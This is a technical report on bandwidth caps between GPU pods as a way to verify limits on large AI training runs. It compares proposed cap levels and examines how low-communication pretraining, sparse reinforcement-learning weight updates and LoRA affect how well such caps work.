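Image generation came much closer to the 1 MB/s limit, peaking at 700 KB/s with one request every two seconds on a node with two GPUs of a 2020 design. A pod of 72 current chips could produce many more images in the same time and would probably exceed the limit. Text could exceed it too, since the paper's estimate for such a pod is 1.4 MB/s. The limit worked for the setup tested, but an agreement could not simply apply it to larger pods.

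The low-communication run was the hardest test. The two nodes trained separately for 500 steps between exchanges of updates, which cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The system still flagged the run, because traffic during each exchange peaked at well over a hundred times the 1 MB/s threshold.

The low-communication run could also have been detected from its average rate, not just from those peaks. At 2 GB/s, the ordinary run would have needed about 80 minutes to send 10 TB. If the low-communication run took as long, it sent its 100 GB at an average of 20 MB/s, which is 20 times the threshold and far more than 2 GB per hour. With a hard cap of 1 MB/s, sending the data would have taken more than a day, making the run about 20 times as long. That is a large slowdown, but well short of the hundredfold one that Scher and Thiergart aimed for.

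Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their setup differs greatly from a real data center. Their models were small, whereas production systems often spread a model across dozens of GPUs and combine several kinds of parallelism. They did not use KV caching or test the research experiments that occupy many of a developer's chips. They also left reinforcement learning and methods that train only a small fraction of the weights for later work, and warn that a cap may not be effective against either.

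The monitoring was also easy to defeat, because the chips' owner ran the software on its own machines. According to the paper, an average developer could falsify the results without much effort. The program covered only the main network link and the connections inside each node, and the tests did not measure the gap between training and inference in a production cluster.

Moving the limit into separate hardware would make it harder to falsify. Sarbakysh and Moskvin briefly mention a prototype of this kind, built in 2026 by the engineering company Amodo Design. It uses programmable network processors, called DPUs, to limit the bandwidth of each tray, a rack shelf that holds a few chips.

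Limiting traffic this way is simpler than recording it. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests of equipment that computes a short digital fingerprint of each data packet, so that inspectors can later check what crossed a link. On a 400 Gb/s link, a DPU could fingerprint only about 162 Gb/s with its specialized circuits. A server with a 32-core processor kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but not with the smallest packets. A data center would also need such a server on every link. A cap would make fingerprinting much easier, since a link limited to 1 Gb/s carries at most 1/400 as much data in each direction.

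### Lucid Computing's design

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, an August 2026 design from Lucid Computing, proposes a much higher cap of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction for a pod of 72 GB200 GPUs, averaged over a minute. Lucid, which develops ways to verify how chips are used, intends the cap to prevent the training of models much larger than today's best ones while letting the pods serve existing models at full speed.

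Lucid based the cap on the most traffic that inference could plausibly produce. It assumed a mixture-of-experts model the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable, which it estimates has six trillion weights and uses 400 billion of them for each token. At full speed, the pod could read about 450,000 prompt tokens per second. At four bytes per token, this is 1.8 MB/s, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and formatting. Prompts with many images could raise this to 30–60 MB/s, and the cap is at least twice the top of that range. At this cap, loading the model at one byte per weight would take about 13 hours, which is inconvenient but far more manageable than 75 days.

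Because the cap is so high, the design relies on two other restrictions. First, it limits each pod's memory to what the permitted models need. Second, pods can receive data only through a router, which sends each inference request to a randomly chosen pod. A pod therefore cannot easily send data to a particular other pod, as it would have to if the pods held different parts of one model.

With random routing, an ordinary user's next message in a conversation will usually reach a pod without the KV cache for the earlier ones, so the pod has to process the whole conversation again. Lucid includes this in its traffic estimate but says the effect on performance needs more research. Operators would also have to move web searches, code execution and other tools outside the pod. Lucid expects this to require only modest changes to ordinary text services but to disrupt research and fine-tuning much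 more.

To estimate how well the design would work, Lucid considered a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times its estimate for the current frontier. Training has to store the gradient and other data as well as the weights, which takes 480 TB even with a memory-efficient method that uses eight bytes per weight. A pod's 72 GPUs have 13.5 TB of memory, or 30.5 TB with the memory of its CPUs included, so one copy would occupy at least 16 pods. Low-communication training normally keeps a complete copy within each group of chips and saves bandwidth only between groups. Here each copy would span several pods, so the heavy traffic within it would have to cross the capped links.

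By this estimate, training would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as it would without the restrictions. Bandwidth alone accounts for less than half of this. The cap would slow training by only about 24 times if a developer could use all the pod's memory and compress activations fourfold. Random routing multiplies the penalty by 16, because only one pod in 16 could use any given piece of the data. Lucid therefore recommends that inspectors control which pods share a router. Without that safeguard, its lower estimate falls to about 25 times.

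A 350-fold slowdown would be prohibitive for most developers. In Lucid's example, a training run that would normally occupy about 32,000 GPUs for three months would, under the restrictions, take about four years on 720,000 GPUs and use computing time worth $50 billion to $100 billion. With less generous assumptions about the developer's methods, the slowdown is between 1,500-fold and 8,000-fold. It would be about 140-fold if two further techniques, both unproven at this scale, worked.

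These figures are all untested, because nobody has built the system or tried to defeat it. An AI research tool running on Claude Fable produced the analysis behind them, and Lucid calls them engineering estimates and plans a prototype. The calculation also uses an older pod. A Vera Rubin rack has about 50% more GPU memory, so a developer can divide the model among fewer pods, which reduces the slowdown.

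The minimum slowdown depends even more on the size of the forbidden model. For a model only twice the size of the current frontier, the same method gives a minimum slowdown of roughly 75 times, assuming its activations are as large. Lucid makes no claim about training a model that fits inside one pod, or about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a pod.

A cap at any level works only if no significant data leaves the pod by another route. An owner might use hidden connections, tamper with equipment or adopt new training methods, so Lucid, like Scher and Thiergart, adds cameras and physical inspections.

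### Why the proposed caps differ a thousandfold

Both proposals start from the traffic of a busy inference pod, but they make different assumptions about the pod and its users. The differences multiply to a factor of about 1,000:

| Assumption | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per second in each pod | 40,000 | 450,000 | 11 |
| Bytes per token | 2.1 | 4 | 1.9 |
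| Encryption and formatting | No allowance | 3 times the text | 3 |
| Images in prompts | No allowance | 11 times the text traffic | 11 |
| Cap compared with estimated need | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 |
| Cap in each direction | 125 KB/s | 125 MB/s | 1,000 |

Only the difference in tokens per second reflects newer chips and more efficient models. Images account for just as much of the gap between the two caps, and whether to allow for them is a policy choice. Scher and Thiergart suggest that many pods could handle only text, while inspectors more closely supervise the pods that need more bandwidth. Lucid Computing instead wants a single cap that operators would never notice. An agreement could cut Lucid's cap about tenfold just by keeping image-heavy services in separate pods.

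The proposals also have different targets. Scher and Thiergart want to slow any large training run, including one in which every pod holds a complete copy of the model. Lucid accepts that models of the current size may fit in a pod and focuses on larger ones.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that low-communication training of a model like Llama 3.1 405B needs 13.1 MB/s for a pod of 128 H100s. Lucid's pod is about six times as fast, so it would need about 75 MB/s to train the same model at full speed, which is below Lucid's cap of 125 MB/s. If the assumed savings in communication are achievable, the cap would not by itself slow such a run.

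## Pretraining with infrequent synchronization

Low-communication training lets each copy of a model train separately for tens or hundreds of steps before the copies exchange compressed updates. The more data this saves, the stricter a bandwidth cap has to be. Scher and Thiergart based their cap on an assumed 10,000-fold saving, which nobody had demonstrated. Covenant-72B, a large run completed over the internet by March 2026, cut the data each participant sent by a factor of about 2,200, but cut the data each participant received by much less. These results are for pretraining, and reinforcement learning has a different traffic pattern.

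### How DiLoCo works

Most current methods build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. They adapted it from federated learning, which trains one model on many separate devices that each keep their own data.

All groups of chips start a round with the same shared weights. Each group then trains its own copy on its own part of the data, typically for 30 to 500 steps, without contacting the others. At the end of the round, each group sends the difference between its weights and the shared ones. The groups, or a central server, average these differences and use the result to update the shared weights. Every group then starts the next round from the updated weights.

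Suppose one weight starts a round at 0.50, and two groups end it at 0.56 and 0.52. The average change is +0.04, so simple averaging would set the shared weight to 0.54. DiLoCo instead treats the average change like a gradient and applies a second, "outer" update with momentum, which takes earlier rounds into account. If the weight has been rising for several rounds, the outer update can move it beyond 0.54. In the 2023 experiments, simple averaging performed poorly and momentum worked best.

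The main experiment used a model with 150 million weights and eight groups that exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and computation. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) A single group that ran eight times as many steps in sequence, with the same total computation, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. DiLoCo's parallel training therefore produces a somewhat worse model than sequential training, as does ordinary training on many copies.

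Model quality falls only slightly at first as exchanges become less frequent. When the groups exchanged updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, they sent a twentieth as much data, and perplexity rose by 2.9 percent.

### Average traffic

The average traffic of a group follows from four quantities:

average traffic in each direction = model size in bytes ÷ (steps between exchanges × compression factor × step time)

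Model size here means the size of an uncompressed gradient, at two bytes per weight. Llama 3.1 405B, with its 810 GB gradient and 6.2-second steps, needs 131 GB/s in ordinary training. If the groups exchange updates only every 100 steps and send 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the average falls 400-fold:

810 GB ÷ (100 × 4 × 6.2 s) = 0.33 GB/s

Step time affects the required bandwidth as much as the other factors do. A pod with chips twice as fast finishes each step in half the time, so it needs twice the bandwidth to keep training at full speed. A developer can offset this by giving each pod more text per step.

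The formula assumes that each group receives a single combined update, which is not true of every method. It also does not capture peaks in traffic. In the original DiLoCo, the link between groups is idle for most of the round and then has to carry the whole update at once, while the chips wait. Sarbakysh and Moskvin detected their low-communication test run from these bursts.

### Streaming DiLoCo

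Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, reduced both peak bandwidth and the time chips spent waiting for data. They divided the model into fragments of three layers each and exchanged the fragments at different times. Each fragment still trained for the full interval between its exchanges. The chips kept training while a fragment was in transit and merged the result when it arrived. The groups sent each entry of the update as a 4-bit number.

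The researchers compared Streaming DiLoCo with ordinary training by training a model with one billion weights on 250 billion tokens of text. The data exchanged fell from 4,418 TB to 11 TB, and the peak was an eighth of what it would have been without fragments. Both methods reached the same loss (average prediction error), 2.45. The researchers estimated that over a 1 Gb/s link, ordinary training would have taken 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo 8.75 hours, compared with 6.75 hours with unlimited bandwidth. Their main experiments used only two groups, the easiest case.

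An inspector who looks only for bursts could miss a run of this kind, because its traffic is spread out. But spreading the traffic does not reduce the total, so a limit on the average rate works as well as before.

### Sending only the largest changes

The 4-bit format still sends a number for every weight. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues also tried leaving out most of these numbers, but this damaged the model much more than lowering the precision did. A later method, SparseLoCo, avoids much of this damage through error feedback, in which each group records what it left out and adds most of it to the next update. If a weight moves slightly in the same direction every round, the changes eventually add up to one large enough to send.

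*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes tests of SparseLoCo with up to 32 groups on a model with 512 million weights and with 16 groups on a model with two billion. In the larger test, groups that sent 6.25 percent of the entries every 50 steps trained a better model than groups using DiLoCo.

Lowering precision alone reaches its limit much sooner. In tests of another version of DiLoCo on a two-billion-weight model, 4-bit updates raised the loss by only 0.09 percent over 16-bit updates, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32 percent. SparseLoCo can use 2-bit numbers, presumably because error feedback corrects much of the rounding error in later rounds.

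### Decoupled DiLoCo

Those precision tests come from Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, who mainly wanted to make training more reliable. In earlier versions of DiLoCo, all groups had to keep pace, so one broken or slow group could stop the run. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a central server collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and continues without the rest. Failed groups can rejoin later, and the groups can use chips of different generations.

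The researchers simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average. With eight groups, the cluster did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could adjust the number of chips it used when some failed. Developers may therefore adopt low-communication training even if they have plenty of bandwidth, so a regulator could not assume that a developer using it was trying to get around a cap.

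Quality was similar to that of ordinary training. The largest model compared, with nine billion weights, averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 67.8 and 56.2 with ordinary training. The team notes, however, that a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues got worse results from its version of DiLoCo than from ordinary training, and that later fine-tuning did not close the gap.

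In simulations, Decoupled DiLoCo sharply reduced the bandwidth needed between two data centers. For a model with five billion weights and one-second training steps, keeping the chips computing 90 percent of the time took 104 Gb/s with ordinary training, 1.7 Gb/s with Decoupled DiLoCo, and 0.43 Gb/s with Decoupled DiLoCo using 4-bit updates.

The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. The run was about as fast as one with all the chips in one data center, while ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The researchers call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

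### Covenant-72B

The Google experiments used one company's chips and networks, while Covenant-72B relied on volunteers who joined over the internet and received rewards through a blockchain. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Covenant-72B* as the largest collaborative pretraining run of its kind in both model size and computation.

The model has 72.7 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is 4.8 × 10²³ operations. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with up to 20 per round and an average of 16.9. Each held a complete copy of the model and had at least eight B200s, a recent NVIDIA data center GPU. The run took 6,190 rounds, or about three months at the reported pace.

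In each round, participants trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged SparseLoCo updates. They divided each update into blocks of 4,096 entries and sent only the 64 largest entries in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This averages 0.22 bits per weight, which is 146 times less than a 32-bit number and about 73 times less than a 16-bit gradient. Because participants exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, each sent about 2,200 times less data than if it had sent 16-bit gradients at every step. An update for the whole model was 2 GB, so sending one per round averaged 1.6 MB/s.

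Participants received much more than they sent, because each one downloaded every other participant's update instead of a single average. With 20 participants, this came to 38 GB per round, or 30 MB/s. The reduction in download traffic was therefore only about 115-fold, and it would shrink with more participants. With more than about 74, the compressed updates would together be larger than one uncompressed 16-bit average.

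The exchange took 70 seconds, so participants spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet with a model about one-seventh the size, reached 82.1 percent. The 94.5 percent figure does not account for any loss of quality from exchanging updates less often.

Lidin and colleagues report link speed limits of 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads, but these do not match the amount of data. Downloading 38 GB at 500 Mb/s would take about ten minutes. The figures would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast. Covenant-72B is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary household connection would be enough to train a model of this size.

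The finished model performed about as well as older models of similar size that trained in a single cluster:

| Model | Where it trained | Training tokens | MMLU (exam questions) | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2, 65B | One cluster | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
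| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |
| INTELLECT-1, 10B | Internet | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% |

The models trained on different data, so the table cannot show how much the method reduces quality. Covenant-72B scored 62.5 percent on MMLU until a short final phase with better data raised it to 67.1 percent. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and much better models exist now. A controlled test would require training the same model on the same data in the ordinary way, which is expensive at this size.

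Covenant-72B also took little computation to train by the standards of leading developers. Llama 3.1 405B took about 80 times as much in 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 took about seven times as much.

The run does give a better basis for judging the proposed caps. With the same 2,200-fold saving, a pod of 128 H100s training Llama 3.1 405B would send 60 MB/s, compared with the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart assumed. Their cap of 1 Mb/s would slow this training nearly 500-fold, well above their hundredfold target. Lucid Computing's much faster pod would send about 340 MB/s, so Lucid's cap of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) would slow it almost threefold. Exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every 30 would bring outgoing traffic under Lucid's cap, though the model would probably be somewhat worse.

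### How quality changes with more groups

The most systematic evidence on quality comes from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of many sizes with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 30 steps, and compared the final loss with that of ordinary training. A positive number in the table means that DiLoCo did worse:

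| Weights in the model | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not reported |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

Training with more groups makes the model worse, but the effect is smaller for larger models. From 2.4 billion weights upward, training with two groups did slightly better than ordinary training. With four groups, though, the gap with ordinary training was no smaller at 10 billion weights than at 2.4 billion. This may be because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each model up to 2.4 billion weights but had to predict them for the two largest.

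Small differences in loss can represent a lot of computation. According to the study's fitted curve for ordinary training, reducing the loss by 1.1 percent requires a model about 12 percent larger. Larger models also need proportionally more data, so total computation rises by about a quarter. At 2.4 billion weights, training with eight groups raises the loss by roughly the amount that this extra computation would remove.

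Charles and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the loss from model size and the number of groups. Each doubling of the number of groups raises the predicted loss by 0.8 percent, which takes about 18 percent more computation to make up. A company that links four or eight data centers might accept that increase, but a developer under a bandwidth cap has to treat every pod as a separate group. A run on 32,000 GPUs in pods of 72 would have about 440 groups, and the formula implies that it would need about four times as much computation as a run with one group. This is a rough guess, since the study tested no more than eight groups and the formula leaves out the advantage of larger models. Still, it suggests that a cap could considerably increase the computation needed for training even if all the updates fit under it.

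Other experiments also showed little or no improvement from using more than 8 groups. In the 2023 DiLoCo study, increasing the number of groups from 8 to 64 used eight times as much data and computation but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. In the Decoupled DiLoCo tests, 16 groups did slightly worse than 8, although the team expects larger models and more training data to reduce the difference.

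Charles and colleagues found that larger models lost less quality when the groups exchanged updates less often. They also found that DiLoCo worked well with larger batches than ordinary training did. A larger batch makes each step longer, which reduces the traffic per second.

All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than today's largest ones. The largest models in direct comparisons with ordinary training had about 10 billion weights, while NVIDIA's training comparison for its current chips assumes ten trillion. Leading developers also use mixture-of-experts models, and the largest one in the Decoupled DiLoCo comparison used only 3.8 billion weights per token. The method has shown no sign so far of breaking down as models grow, but predictions for the largest models extrapolate the trend to models about a thousand times larger.

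### Memory

Each group normally has to hold the complete training state, which includes the weights and two numbers per weight that Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps from earlier steps. At 32 bits each, a weight and its two Adam numbers take up 12 bytes, not counting gradients and activations. Llama 3.1 405B therefore needs at least 4.9 TB, which fits in a Vera Rubin rack (20.7 TB) but not in a server with eight H100s.

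DiLoCo stores two more numbers per weight, the shared value and its momentum, which increases the total by two thirds. Streaming DiLoCo keeps these extra numbers in CPU memory and loads only the fragment it needs onto the GPU. For a model with 100 billion weights, Douillard and colleagues estimate that this increases GPU memory use by only 2 percent. Covenant-72B's participants also moved parts of the training state off their GPUs while those parts were not in use.

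The weights and the values Adam stores are much harder to move off the GPUs, because the chips use them at every step. At 12 bytes per weight, a model with ten trillion weights would need 120 TB for these alone, or six Vera Rubin racks. With a cap on each rack, one copy of the model would span several pods, and DiLoCo would not reduce the traffic within that copy. One of these racks can hold the training state of a model with at most 1.7 trillion weights, though more compact number formats or more memory per rack would raise this limit.

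For this reason, a bandwidth cap works best against models too large to fit in a pod. For smaller models, its effect depends on how much dividing the run into many groups hurts training and how much traffic remains after compression.

### Training over the internet and across data centers

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between companies that spread a training run across several of their own clusters and communities that train a model over the internet without central control. Both can use DiLoCo, but they face different constraints.

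For communities, the main constraint is the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralized training is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at the scale of leading models. But Epoch AI considers it unlikely that decentralized developers will gather that much computing power this decade. Covenant-72B fits this assessment. Its 20 participants needed a minimum of only about 160 GPUs in total, while a large company can use tens of thousands. It used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, whose developers published their report some 15 months earlier, so growth between the two was slower than 20-fold a year.

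A single site may not have enough electricity for all the chips a company has. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they turn to this approach.

A company with its own fiber may not need DiLoCo. The chips at each site can combine their gradients before sending them, so only one gradient per site crosses the long-distance link at each step. For Llama 3.1 405B, this takes 131 GB/s, or about 1 Tb/s, in each direction. The 83 km DriveNets link, at 111.2 Tb/s, could send the gradient in about 0.06 seconds, or 0.12 seconds if 111.2 Tb/s is the total for both directions. Distance alone does little to limit training over links like this.

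Someone trying to avoid regulation would have to use slower connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated this case and found that low bandwidth did more to raise the cost of training than to prevent it.

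## Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Low-communication pretraining still requires every group of chips to exchange updates with the others. Reinforcement learning needs much less of this exchange, because most of its chips only run the model. The model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers use this method after pretraining to teach a model to reason, write code and use tools. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning. A bandwidth cap designed to block the exchange of gradients may do little to slow it.

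### What crosses a pod boundary in each step

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe a training run in enough detail to trace its data traffic. Their company, Prime Intellect, which had earlier trained INTELLECT-1, combined one central training cluster with volunteers' chips around the world to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights.

In each step, the volunteers' chips generated 16 answers, called rollouts, to each of 256 math and programming questions. Software scored each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not, with a small deduction for missing a requested length. The central cluster then updated the weights so that answers scoring above the average for their question became more likely and the others less likely, and sent the new weights to the volunteers for the next rollouts.

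| Stage | Data that crosses the boundary | Amount in each INTELLECT-2 step |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Questions, into the generating pods | Well under 1 MB |
| Scoring | Rollouts, out to the training cluster | About 80 MB, if answers average 10,000 tokens |
| Updating | Gradients, if the training chips fill several pods | None outside the central cluster |
| Sending weights | New weights, into every generating pod | 62 GB |

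The new weights are nearly 800 times as large as the rollouts and travel in only one direction. The generating chips don't need to exchange data with each other. To an inspector who measures only traffic, a generating pod looks like one that serves customers and reloads its model unusually often.

Rollouts also take most of the computation. In INTELLECT-2 they used about 4.5 times as many operations as the updates, or 82 percent of the total. One reason is that the team kept generating answers until it had enough questions with mixed scores. If all 16 answers to a question receive the same score, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from them. Rollouts may take an even larger share of chip time, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their maximum speed in reinforcement learning,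 compared with 15 to 35 percent in pretraining.

### How old the weights may be

Sending INTELLECT-2's weights to the volunteers took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mb/s. Neither side had to wait for the transfer, because the volunteers' chips kept generating answers with older weights while the central cluster trained on answers it already had. Each training step took 21 or 22 minutes. The drawback is that the model learns from stale answers, generated by an earlier version of it.

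Training on moderately stale rollouts seems harmless. In a preliminary test with a model of 1.5 billion weights, Jaghouar and colleagues found that rollouts up to four steps old worked as well as fresh ones. In *Laminar* (2025), a system that lets each rollout proceed at its own pace, the weights were typically fewer than three versions old. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) cite a recommended maximum of eight. These counts are not strictly comparable, since each step of the main INTELLECT-2 run included eight updates to the weights.

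The limit on staleness depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model. In the experiments with Llama models in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), training collapsed when staleness multiplied by the learning rate exceeded a roughly constant value. A developer with slow links could therefore halve the learning rate and tolerate about twice the staleness, but the model would learn less from each update.

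Staleness has other causes besides slow links. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), some of it builds up while the model is writing an answer and some while the finished answer waits for the training chips. Long answers go stale even on the fastest network, so developers have good reason to look for methods that tolerate staleness even without bandwidth limits.

Scher and Thiergart would make an exception for loading models, such as full bandwidth once every 48 hours. Miahi and Belilovsky trained their models for 400 updates. If generating pods needed new weights at least every eight updates, such a run would need 50 transfers, which would take 100 days at one every 48 hours. The cap would therefore slow reinforcement learning severely, unless the developer could also send new weights within the cap between exceptions.

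### Sending only the weights that changed

Most of the data in a full copy of the weights is redundant. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of the weights are identical before and after an update, in the 16-bit format that the chips calculate with. The training chips also keep a more precise 32-bit copy, where small changes add up. At a typical learning rate, one update moves a weight of 0.05 by about 0.000003, but the neighboring 16-bit values are about 0.00024 apart. A weight that starts in the middle of its rounding interval has to move in the same direction for about 40 updates before its 16-bit value changes.

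Their method, PULSESync, sends only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. The receiving chips get exactly the same weights as they would from a full copy, so model quality is unaffected. In live runs over the public internet with models of seven billion weights, PULSESync cut the average transfer 130-fold, from 14 GB to 108 MB. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that, for a model of this size with 50 seconds of computing between transfers, chips could stay busy 90 percent of the time with a 0.2 Gb/s connection, compared with 20 Gb/s for full copies.

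The pattern held in five models from three families. Even after eight updates, fewer than 2 percent of the weights had changed, so one combined transfer is much smaller than eight separate ones. The pattern depends on the low learning rates used in reinforcement learning, and higher rates made training unstable in these experiments. The largest model had only seven billion weights, so the reduction in data transfer for a leading model is an extrapolation.

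Other developers have reached similar results. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, estimate a 100-fold saving. They note that sending weights usually adds little overhead on fast networks but can become the main bottleneck between data centers. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes several more systems, including one that sends sparse updates over wide-area networks. Some of these systems need extra memory to store an old copy of the weights so they can find the changes.

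The update stage is harder to spread out. Miahi and Belilovsky divided it among four groups of chips by combining sparse updates with DiLoCo. For a model with seven billion weights, each group sent 1.77 GB per exchange instead of 30.5 GB, and the models did about as well on math problems as with DiLoCo alone. But the groups could train for only four or eight steps between exchanges, compared with 30 to 500 in pretraining, because the rollouts became too stale over longer intervals.

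### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The weights in a layer form large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA trains two narrow matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and d columns. The model then calculates with

W + B × A

For a d × d weight matrix, full training changes d² weights, while LoRA trains 2dr added weights, or d ÷ 2r times fewer. The developer chooses the rank, r. Many of the matrices in Llama 3.1 405B have 16,384 rows. For a square matrix of this size, LoRA at rank 16 trains about 524,000 weights instead of 268 million, or 512 times fewer. At the same rank, the added weights for all the matrices in the model's layers take up about 1.2 GB, compared with 810 GB for the model.

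LoRA also saves memory, because the fixed weights don't need gradients or the extra values that Adam stores. Nearly all the weights take only two bytes each, so a Vera Rubin rack could fine-tune a model with several trillion weights, compared with at most 1.7 trillion in full training. Large models are much harder to pretrain than to fine-tune inside a capped pod.

The AI company Thinking Machines reports that LoRA performs as well as full training for reinforcement learning, even at small ranks, because each step teaches the model very little. INTELLECT-2's 4,096 right-or-wrong scores contain at most 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes, and even a small set of added weights can store that. kalomaze notes in *RL Learning with LoRA* that LoRA does less well when the training data contains a lot of new information, as in some fine-tuning on written examples. By the same reasoning, LoRA is poorly suited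 to pretraining on trillions of tokens.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a post by Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA works better on all of a model's matrices than on the attention layers alone, and that it needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full training. The post also reports that in some cases LoRA handles large batches less well than full training, and that raising the rank does not help. This could matter under a bandwidth cap, because larger batches are an easy way to exchange updates less often.

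Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways, even when they score equally. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, show for a simplified one-layer model that a low rank can limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. This limit may keep training stable but could become a handicap in a very long run.

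### Transfer times under the proposed caps

The table shows how long different updates would take under Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s cap and Lucid Computing's 1 Gb/s cap. The figures for sparse updates assume the savings that Miahi and Belilovsky measured on much smaller models.

| Update | Size | At 1 Mb/s | At 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, all weights | 62 GB | 6 days | 8 minutes |
| INTELLECT-2, changed weights only | 0.5 GB | 1 hour | 4 seconds |
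| Llama 3.1 405B, all weights | 810 GB | 75 days | 1.8 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B, changed weights only | 6 GB | 14 hours | 50 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 405B, LoRA at rank 16 | 1.2 GB | 3 hours | 10 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 405B, LoRA at rank 1 | 0.08 GB | 10 minutes | Under 1 second |
| Llama 3.1 405B, sparse exchange between training groups | 94 GB | 9 days | 13 minutes |

Lucid's bandwidth limit would barely affect any of the smaller updates. Its random routing would not be much of an obstacle to sending out new weights either. It makes it difficult to reach one particular pod, but here every generating pod needs the same data. (Lucid's design does not appear to address this arrangement.)

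The stricter cap would still block transfers of full copies of the weights and exchanges between training groups, but LoRA updates could fit under it. If steps take about 20 minutes, as in INTELLECT-2, and training can use rollouts up to four steps old, a transfer can take up to 80 minutes. A rank-1 update for Llama would take 10 minutes. It is uncertain whether so low a rank is enough for the long, varied training of a leading model.

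Some developers may eventually train models continuously on their work for real users, with the answers those users receive also serving as rollouts. Hu and colleagues list online reinforcement learning among the uses that would benefit from smaller updates, but their estimate comes from a simplified cost model, not from measurements of such a service. INTELLECT-2 and the live runs of Miahi and Belilovsky used fixed sets of math and programming problems. The published traffic figures are therefore weak evidence about learning during deployment.

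### How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning

OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, and much of the growth then shifted to reinforcement learning. But in June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described developers' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with their spending on pretraining.

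The share is larger now, but its size is hard to establish. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, disclosed that it used more compute for reinforcement learning on its model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the base model. That is one model, and Cursor is not among the largest developers. For the leading models there are only general indications. Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likens the resource demands of post-training now to the situation of pretraining in early 2023, when it was moving out of reach for most researchers.

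Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), but Anthropic has not published a breakdown. Developers usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons.

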